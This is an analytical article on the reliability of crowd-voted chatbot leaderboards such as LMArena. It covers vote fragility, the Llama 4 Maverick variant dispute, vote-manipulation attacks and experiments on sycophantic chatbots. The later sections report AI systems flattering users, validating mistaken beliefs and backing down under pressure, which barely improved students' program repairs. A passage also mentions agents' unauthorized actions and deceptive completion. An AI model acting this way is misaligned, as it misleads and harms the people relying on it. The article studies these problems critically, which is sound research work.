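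Oddly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. In LMArena's examples, the very negative answer bluntly dismisses a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The negative one corrects the user's wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong. If these examples are typical, very negative answers may have won more often because voters forgave bluntness in an answer that was right.

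### Two votes out of 57,477

A developer that uses the ranking to choose between versions needs to know how easily it could change. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which chatbot ranked first. Testing every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two chatbots' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly.

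In an older Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes was enough to swap the two versions of GPT-4 in first and second place. Removing three changed which chatbots were in the top five. In the two votes that decided first place, a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th.

Upsets like these have a large influence because, in the Bradley–Terry model, each result moves a chatbot's score in proportion to how unexpected it was. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of winning, a win raises its score by 0.1 units and a loss lowers it by 0.9, so one upset cancels nine expected wins. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that such voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention. They may also have had good reasons, since a weak chatbot sometimes gives the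 better answer.

Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would be most damaging, but losing two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing. The two versions of GPT-4 were also nearly tied, so first place meant little. In the same test on NBA results, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

Of the chatbot rankings Huang and colleagues tested, the hardest to change was from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges. Changing first place required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because with AI judges it still took the removal of 1.7% of MT-bench votes, a much larger share than in Arena. MT-bench also includes only six models, and wide gaps between them would make any ranking more stable.

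The broader patterns are reliable even if a few votes could change which model ranks first. Two votes couldn't account for a 31-point gap in win rate across thousands of refusals. These patterns matter more than first place in training, because a preference model learns from all the votes. In a release decision, a developer risks choosing one version over another because of a difference that a few odd votes could reverse.

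### Who votes, and how carefully

Arena's voters get free access to leading chatbots, but nobody pays them to judge carefully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated random voting by replacing a share of the votes in a public Arena dataset of about 55,000, treating the original votes as correct. With 10% replaced, two of the three chatbots they followed moved by five places, one from 39th to 34th and the other from 36th to 41st. The third stayed at 21st. With 5% replaced, none moved more than two places.

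The figure of 10% is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues found no studies of how the average visitor to such a site behaves, so they could not estimate how many votes are careless. (They also simulated deliberate manipulation, which is a separate problem.)

The researchers then studied raters who were trying hard. Four computer science students compared answers to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" They had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. They judged each answer's thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

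The study included only four students, but if careful judges disagree this much, asking voters to slow down may make their votes more reflective without making them agree. Zhao and colleagues argue that this disagreement isn't simply noise, because it can show that two chatbots are about equally good on a question. Such disagreement also makes careless voting hard to detect, since a random vote on an open question looks just like a sincere minority opinion.

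Voters' habits are easier to check than single votes. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, on the grounds that these users vote arbitrarily. This probably improves the ranking, but it could also exclude people with consistent, uncommon tastes. The site's description of the filter is too brief to rule that out.

Little is known about who the voters are. Liu plausibly describes them as mostly English-speaking and comfortable with technology, but gives no data. Their prompts are better documented. Arena classes about a third of them as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level.

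The mix of voters and prompts also changes when Arena changes the site. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it started counting those votes. These votes come from people who had opened a chat with one model, and their prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding. A chatbot's score can therefore change even if nobody has changed their mind, because different people are voting on different questions.

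### What happens after the vote

The public records contain the prompt, the two answers, the names of the chatbots and the vote. They don't include a later judgment by the same voter, so nobody can calculate from them how many voters would make the same choice after reflection. Collecting more votes of this kind would only make the estimate of momentary approval more precise.

Style control predicts how people would have voted on the spot if the answers had been equally long and similarly formatted. The adjusted ranking could be closer to what voters would endorse on reflection, or further from it if they would still value the extra detail a week later. To find out, Arena would have to ask some of its voters to choose again after they had used an answer.

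Since June 2026, Arena has ranked models that carry out longer tasks by signals other than votes, such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. Downloading a file takes more commitment than voting for the better of two answers, but users can still do it before they discover a problem. The tenant, for example, would download her letter before sending it and discover the offending paragraph only when her landlord replied.

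## The disputes over leaderboard gaming

In April 2025, Meta gave people who consult Arena's leaderboard a reason to check their assumption that voters judged the same models that developers released.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta announced its new open-weight models, which anyone could download and run, in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, the larger of the two models it released that day, but credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download. The experimental version ranked second on the site, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

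Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Nathan Lambert called the announcement "sneaky" and criticized Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* was more lenient. Arena did not expressly forbid customized models, and Meta had entered this one under an accurate name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But Meta had not warned readers that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

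On April 8 the site's operators said in a statement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to revise their rules. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. By April 12 the downloadable version had joined the leaderboard in 32nd place.

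The drop from second to 32nd exaggerates the difference, because many models have nearly the same score. The Decoder pointed out that even an old Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. Still, a gap of 30 places is unlikely to be due to chance.

In a statement to TechCrunch, reprinted by AINews, Meta said the model behind the advertised score was a chat-optimized version it had experimented with "that also performs well on LM Arena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said users were seeing uneven quality because some services had not finished setting up the model. Neither reply explains why Meta advertised a score from a model it did not release.

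In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving to found a company that would compete with this kind of AI. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was therefore not describing his own work, but his account fits what Meta's announcement disclosed about Arena.

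### The private variants

At the end of April 2025, researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 68-page critique of Chatbot Arena. They studied about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Cohere develops its own chatbots, and the study began after its researchers noticed that one of these chatbots appeared in few battles. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that the paper discloses this.

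The critics objected mainly to private testing before a release, which let a developer see the score of each variant, release the best one and keep the other scores secret. Between January and March 2025 they collected battles from the site and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they attributed it to that company. By this count, which can only be approximate, Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, Google had tested ten, the small developer Reka one, and academic laboratories none.

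In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favoring anyone. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI.

The figure of nine is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it appears, because Cohere's researchers submitted variants for their investigation and reported that the company had never done so before. In the same response, LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every developer may test several variants. If the old policy did not make this clear, smaller developers could easily have missed it. Whether LMArena told only some companies that they could test several variants remains in dispute.

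LMArena also emphasized that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison found this reply disappointing, because a developer can see all the scores before deciding which model to release. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model stating how many variants its developer had tested and what they scored.

### The best of 27

Choosing the highest score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so some variants get lucky. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this luck. For a chatbot in evenly matched battles against opponents with known scores, it is roughly 2/√n in Bradley–Terry units, where n is the number of votes. Multiplying by 174 converts it to points on the Elo scale. LMArena used to collect 2,000 votes before it listed a model that it had tested in advance, which gives

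174 × 2 / √2000 ≈ 8 points

A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. To find how far the best one overshoots on average, let Φ(x) be the probability that a variant's error is below x standard errors, and φ(x) the height of the bell curve at x. Any of the 27 can come first, and the other 26 must then fall below it:

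average error of the best = ∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0

The best of 27 identical models scores about 2.0 standard errors, or 16 points, too high. A real lead of 16 points would mean winning about 52 battles in 100, but 16 points can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

The critics tested this on the site itself by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the charge, because a developer who reports only the higher score takes advantage of that noise.

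The critics also ran a simulation, and their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores the critics had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is a plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone.

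LMArena is also right that the effect of luck shrinks as new people vote. Adding 2,000 new votes to the original 2,000 would cut the 16 extra points to about eight, and adding 18,000 would cut them to fewer than two. But developers announce their rankings on the day of release, when the score is least reliable.

Real variants differ, however. The critics also entered two versions of a larger Aya Vision model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap was probably a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions, and more votes would not remove that part of the effect of choosing one over the other.

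An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that two qualities determine how much voters like a variant. One is usefulness that they would still appreciate a week later, and the other is charm that works only on the spot. Across the 27 variants, usefulness varies with a standard deviation of 9 points, charm with one of 12, and luck with one of 8. If the three are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of

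√(9² + 12² + 8²) = 17 points

The best variant then leads the average one by about 2.0 × 17, or 34 points. Each source contributes to this lead in proportion to its square:

- luck: 34 × 64/289 ≈ 7.5 points
- usefulness: 34 × 81/289 ≈ 9.5 points
- charm: 34 × 144/289 ≈ 17 points

Fresh votes would remove the 7.5 points of luck and confirm the other 26.5. LMArena argued that any sizable gain must come from "substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In this example the winning variant is more useful than the average one, but most of its lasting advantage is charm. With other numbers, usefulness could account for most of it, but the votes would look the same.

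### Unequal battles and removed models

Developers also learn from the battles, because they receive a real user's question each time one of their models takes part. The critics estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while no Reka model ever took part in more than 3.3%.

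LMArena answered that it deliberately shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy using them. It also disputed a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, saying that this left out open-weight models such as Llama and that the true figure for open models was 40.9%. The critics' figures of 8.8% and 29.7% may refer to separate groups of models, in which case they add up to 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

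More battles make a model's score more precise but don't by themselves raise it. The advantage comes from how a developer can use the questions. To measure this advantage, the critics trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o chose between each copy's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B. The critics also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

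| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The critics concluded that training on Arena data mainly improves performance on Arena. They also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared on the site again, word for word, the next month.

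LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment is not evidence about scores on Arena. That objection is overstated, because rankings on Arena-Hard closely match those on Arena. But the match was found among existing models and might not hold for one trained on Arena data. Nobody has shown that this training would produce a gain anywhere near 112% with human voters. The gain may also reflect a real improvement, since a model that has practiced on people's real questions may answer such questions better, and a multiple-choice test would not detect that.

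The last major charge was that LMArena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models by reducing their chance of appearing to almost zero, although it publicly listed only 47 as retired. The difference between open-weight models (88% retired) and proprietary ones (80%) was modest. Retirement can still distort the ranking, because the Bradley–Terry model uses shared opponents to compare chatbots that never faced each other. This works only if the questions stay similar, but the share of Arena prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to little more than half by January 2025. A retired chatbot that was good at Russian would therefore have missed many of the battles that suited it.

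The critics used four imaginary models to show that retiring one halfway through, as the tasks changed, could reorder all four. They gave the models sharply different strengths, so the demonstration doesn't show how far the real ranking was off. LMArena did not contest the critics' point and agreed to mark retired models publicly.

### Fake votes

The charges so far assume that the voters were sincere. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on Arena offline, assuming the site had no defenses, and found that roughly a thousand votes were enough to promote a chosen model or demote its rivals. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because an attacker could usually tell which model had written an answer.

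The real site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. The researchers worked with its developers to add more protections, including login and reCAPTCHA, a test that separates people from programs. By their analysis, these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. Removing just two votes reversed the order of two nearly tied models in the older Arena data, but an attacker has to change a score that other people's votes keep stable.

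### New rules

LMArena began changing its rules within weeks of the critique. It revised its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to state that all developers may test several variants, and from June 2025 it kept a public list of retired models. It also promised to publish every vote behind the leaderboard from July. The policy that LMArena (2025) adopted in September omits that promise and commits it to releasing only "a fraction of the data". Under the September policy, if a model was on the site before its release, its score counts as preliminary until enough new people have voted.

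The April 2026 rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) cover a situation similar to the Llama 4 case. A developer can now have a model's score on the leaderboard shortly before general release, but must confirm in writing that the scored and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. The rules also make a public model's chance of appearing in a battle "typically uniform", although Arena can still show new and leading models more often.

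In April 2026, developers could also choose a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) for a public model. A prompt can make the same model chattier on Arena than elsewhere. The policy in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer contains the sentence allowing developers to choose one.

The October policy still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its score settles. The critics had asked Arena to ban withdrawals, limit the number of variants and publish every variant's score. The preliminary label addresses luck, but a reader still can't tell from the leaderboard whether a model was its developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

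### A business built on votes

Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and this business has grown quickly. According to Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, its annualized revenue rose from $30 million in 2025 to an estimated $100 million in June 2026. Arena (2026) also reports $100 million, along with more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

This creates a conflict of interest, although the critics accused Arena of favoring large developers, not of selling places on the leaderboard. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to be strict, because a high rank is worth little to a customer if nobody trusts the ranking.

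Arena launched AutoEval on July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEval ranks models without asking anyone to vote on them, using a preference model that Arena trained on millions of past votes. Arena says it takes real prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The preference model scores both answers and converts the difference into a fractional vote, such as 0.62 for the new answer and 0.38 for the other. Arena then combines these votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual.

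AutoEval could give small developers an estimate that they would otherwise wait weeks for. But if developers can run it on unreleased versions, they can also test many and choose the best much more easily. New human votes correct a lucky score, while more fractional votes from the same preference model would repeat its mistakes. If past voters overrated cheerful padding, AutoEval will probably overrate it too, even after voters have tired of it.

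Other recent products depend less on what people like. On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents (models that carry out longer tasks) by how often they misbehave in real sessions. It counts unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The index is useful alongside votes because a voter could easily miss an agent's false claim to have finished a job.

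Such measures can also be flawed. Until September 30, Arena's "steerability" score for agents counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none could not score. Arena changed the formula to count every turn it can judge.

### If nobody gamed the leaderboard

Even if Arena had published every variant's score, given all models an equal number of battles and kept out every fake vote, the experimental Maverick might still have ranked near the top, since none of the critics claimed that its votes were insincere. If Meta had released that version, its announcement would have been accurate, and everyone who downloaded Maverick would have received the longer, emoji-filled answers that Arena's visitors preferred.

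Arena's founders would defend letting ordinary people decide which answers are better. Co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos has argued that a person doesn't need a doctorate to have a valuable opinion, according to ZDNet Korea. Another co-founder, Ion Stoica, recalled that almost all the experts they asked to judge answers declined for lack of time. These are good reasons to ask the public, and the Llama 4 affair doesn't show that experts would have been harder to charm.

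Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, suggested looking instead at OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models and ranks the models by how much its customers use them. These customers pay for the models they choose, often run their own tests, and bear the consequences if they choose badly. Willison warned that one large customer could distort such a ranking. Price also affects it, so a model may be popular only because it is cheap. Still, a company that keeps using a model for months has had time to discover its faults, while a visitor to Arena usually votes after one question.

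Better rules can ensure that voters judge the same model the public will get, and that its developer hasn't presented a lucky score as evidence of quality. But they can't separate the 17 points gained from charm in the example above from the 9.5 gained from usefulness, because both come from honest votes.

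## Experiments on agreement, confidence and user ratings

Arena's records show which answers people chose, but nobody controlled what the answers contained. In an experiment, researchers can give some people a chatbot that agrees with them and give others one that doesn't, then compare the ratings and what people do next.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) described pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features and used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted which answer annotators chose. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful answers, other things being equal.

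In the other study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) generated answers that varied in how assertive they sounded. Annotators preferred the assertive ones, and the assertive wording also distorted their judgments of which answers contained errors. A confident answer can therefore get higher ratings both because people like how it sounds and because they miss its mistakes.

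Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to account for this by having an AI grader judge whether users' claims were valid and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In 12,759 Arena comparisons, the more agreeable answer won 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one won 19.8% of the time. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in Arena, 10.6 in HH-RLHF and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues had found a 12-point preference for optimistic, uncritical answers in Community Alignment, so people may value encouragement without wanting agreement.

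Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. Their Arena figures don't fit that conclusion well. The gap favoring agreement was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships, though the 23.4 figure may rest on little more than 100 comparisons. The gap was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) as for low-stakes ones (7.8 points).

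A weak preference can still matter in training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. In the earlier example, training turned a preference of only 55% into 88%. But the two answers usually came from different chatbots, and the agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

### Advice after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, in which the researchers controlled the AI's agreement with participants.

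In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants, who didn't know the verdict, read a reply that either endorsed or criticized "their" behavior, wrote a message to the other person and answered questions on seven-point scales. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. A sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

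The table gives the effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
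| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The participants' letters to the other person followed the same pattern. After a critical reply, 75% included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

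The effects on how people judged themselves were smaller when they discussed their own disputes than when they imagined being in one. Nobody knew who had been in the right in the participants' own disputes, so some participants may have deserved the chatbot's support and owed no apology. The imagined disputes had a verdict, but it reflected the norms of one internet forum.

Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The 0.46-point difference in quality ratings could therefore arise because participants rated agreement higher, criticism lower, or both.

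These results bear on the fourth test for a click, that the system being judged did not produce the judgment. The sycophantic chatbot made people surer that they had behaved well. That gave them more reason to think a chatbot that took their side had given good advice, so their ratings may depend partly on confidence that came from the chatbot itself. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

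In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. People who thought the reply came from an AI rated its quality 0.64 points lower, but it changed their views of the dispute just as much.

### Four versions of one chatbot

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism. A developer also needs to know how an ordinary chatbot would do, and whether more flattery would raise its ratings further. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The versions differed only in their system prompts:

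- The *objective* version had instructions to value accuracy over agreement, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.
- The *baseline* version had no added instructions.
- The *soft-sycophantic* version began by affirming the user's view and raised any concerns gently.
- The *hard-sycophantic* version had instructions never to say that the user was wrong, and to back down if the user objected.

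Naveed and Fain first ran the four versions through standard tests without human participants. In one, a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In another, the researchers gave the chatbot both sides of a conflict separately and counted how often it told each side that they were not at fault.

| Result | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
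|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Sided with both parties to a conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

The instructions greatly changed whether the model stuck to its answers, with little effect on what it could answer. The baseline was already quite sycophantic. On two-option questions about language research, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, while a model that ignored that view would agree about half the time. The objective version agreed 54.8% of the time and the hard-sycophantic version 89.5%.

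In the first of two user studies, 200 people talked with one of the four versions about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They averaged 3.4 exchanges per topic and then rated the conversation on five-point scales. The objective version scored lower than the baseline by 0.64 points on satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90), 0.78 on respect and 0.52 on trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions on satisfaction and respect.

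Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the baseline. If this holds more widely, ratings give a developer little reason to make an agreeable chatbot more agreeable, but a strong reason not to make it less so. However, the baseline already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for higher ratings. A company that tests a change on millions of users could also detect a gain far too small to show up among 200 people.

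Naveed and Fain call their main result an accuracy–approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks. The instructions that protected accuracy in one task lowered approval of the chatbot in the other. This doesn't show that people prefer false answers to true ones, because none of the three proposals has a correct answer and no participant saw a chatbot defend or abandon a fact.

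Those instructions changed more than agreement. They told the objective version to skip unnecessary praise, admit uncertainty and stop once it had made its point, while they told the sycophantic versions to be warm and sound confident. People may have rated the objective version lower because it was less warm, hedged more or gave shorter answers. Arena's voters tend to prefer longer ones.

People changed their opinions in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference among the four versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline, but the overall difference among the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Losing some confidence can be a sensible response to a good objection, and a person who leaves a conversation less sure and less satisfied may have thought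 harder than one who enjoyed it.

In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They wrote a draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions and revised the draft themselves. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback.

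The emails improved by 0.30 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic version to 0.34 with the objective one. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, final scores did not differ significantly between versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with seven for the soft-sycophantic version, but the extra words did not noticeably improve the emails.

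This is limited evidence against the idea that sycophancy always spoils people's work. The emails were short, and 64% of the writers rated their own English writing as advanced. The adjusted difference between the objective version and the baseline could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to +0.18 points, and 0.18 is more than half the average improvement. The grader also assessed the writing, not whether a property manager would act on it.

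### Help that made things worse

Agreement did considerable damage on a harder task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order.

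Both chatbots ran on the same model. Before either replied, another AI model compared the student's question with the solution and identified any misconceptions in the question. Both chatbots received this information, but only the sycophantic one was instructed to validate what the student believed. The other usually corrected the mistake unprompted. It was probably a better tutor than an ordinary chatbot, which wouldn't have the help of an answer key.

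Bo and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved on the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On average, students achieved 49% of it with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on them about equally, but they spent more of their time with the sycophantic one on advice that didn't help.

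Participants' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. When asked to compare the chatbots, only seven of the 24 participants described a difference related to sycophancy, and twelve had noticed no difference. One student got a worse result with the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was because they had asked it uninformed questions.

With so few students, Bo and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference in the ratings. Students' answers to one question did match the difference in results. When asked whether their program had significantly improved, they gave higher marks to the session with the less sycophantic chatbot. They could base this answer on the program's performance scores, which they were able to see. A developer may learn more by asking users whether their problem was solved than by asking whether the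 chatbot was helpful.

The preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and chose to talk to the agreeable ones. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a challenging one had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

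### How praise misleads a careful person

Even careful people can be misled in this way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models sycophancy as a sampling problem, in which a user forms her beliefs from evidence that the chatbot has selected to suit her.

Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 60% chance that her letter is good. She believes that the chatbot praises 90% of good letters and 30% of bad ones. If it praises hers, the probability that the letter is good rises to

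(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

If the chatbot really praises 90% of all letters, good or bad, its praise tells her nothing:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60

If she asks three times, gets praise each time and treats each answer as independent evidence, her confidence reaches 98%. Her arithmetic is correct, and her only mistake is about what kind of chatbot she is using, which she can't discover from the praise. If she gave a thumbs-up at this point, it would be sincere.

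### Agreement, tone or missed errors

These experiments leave open three explanations for the higher ratings. People may like agreement, dislike a cold tone, or fail to notice errors. A developer would respond differently to each. If tone were the whole problem, a chatbot could keep correcting people but do it more kindly.

There is good evidence that people approve of agreement itself. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and tone separately, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Agreement raised quality ratings, but tone had no significant effect on them. Rathje and colleagues traced people's enjoyment of chatbots that agreed with them to validation, and traced the shift toward extreme attitudes to a one-sided selection of facts.

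Tone could still have contributed to the objective version's low ratings. A machine-like reply can be neutral without being curt, and Naveed and Fain's instructions called for directness. They say they can't separate the effect of agreement from that of style. Bo and colleagues kept the sentiment of their two chatbots similar, and people rated the one that corrected them about as helpful and enjoyable as the other. Students trying to fix a program may also be more open to correction than people being told that they treated a friend badly.

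Missed errors probably explain some of the ratings in Bo and colleagues' study, and Hosking and colleagues' work suggests that confident wording makes errors harder to spot. But missed errors can't explain all of the ratings, because people rated the objective version lower even in discussions of policy, where there was often no factual error to miss.

A single experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would have people answer questions with known answers, so that some are right and some wrong. They would then randomly decide whether the chatbot agrees with each person, whether it sounds warm or curt, and whether it sounds confident or hesitant. Before collecting ratings, they would tell a random half of the participants the correct answer.

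| Explanation | Ratings it predicts |
|---|---|
| People like agreement | Agreement scores higher even among people who have learned that they were wrong |
| People dislike a cold tone | Warm replies score higher whether or not they agree |
| People miss errors | Mistaken agreement scores higher only among people who have not learned the answer |

The same comparison could test the effect of confident wording. If confident wording raises ratings by hiding errors, its advantage on wrong answers should disappear once people know which answers are wrong, but the advantage should remain if people simply enjoy a confident tone.

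All three explanations could be partly right, and the experiment would estimate how much each contributes. Suppose people who don't know the answer rate mistaken agreement 0.6 points higher than a polite correction, and people who know the answer rate it 0.2 points higher. Missed errors would then account for 0.4 points of the first group's 0.6-point gap, and a liking for agreement would account for the other 0.2.

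Measuring a change in a gap takes more people than measuring the gap itself. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ and N people are divided equally, the standard errors are

difference between two groups: 2σ / √N

change in that difference across four groups: 4σ / √N

With σ = 1 and N = 800, these standard errors are 0.07 and 0.14 points. A change of 0.4 points would be nearly three times the larger one, so an experiment the size of those Cheng and colleagues ran would have a good chance of detecting it. All 800 participants would need to have answered wrongly, so the researchers would have to recruit more than 800 people.

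### What a rating at the end of a session leaves out

Telling people the correct answer before they rate would bring their judgment closer to reflective endorsement, but only for questions that have one. People in a quarrel can't be given a correct answer, so they would have to wait and see how the other person responds.

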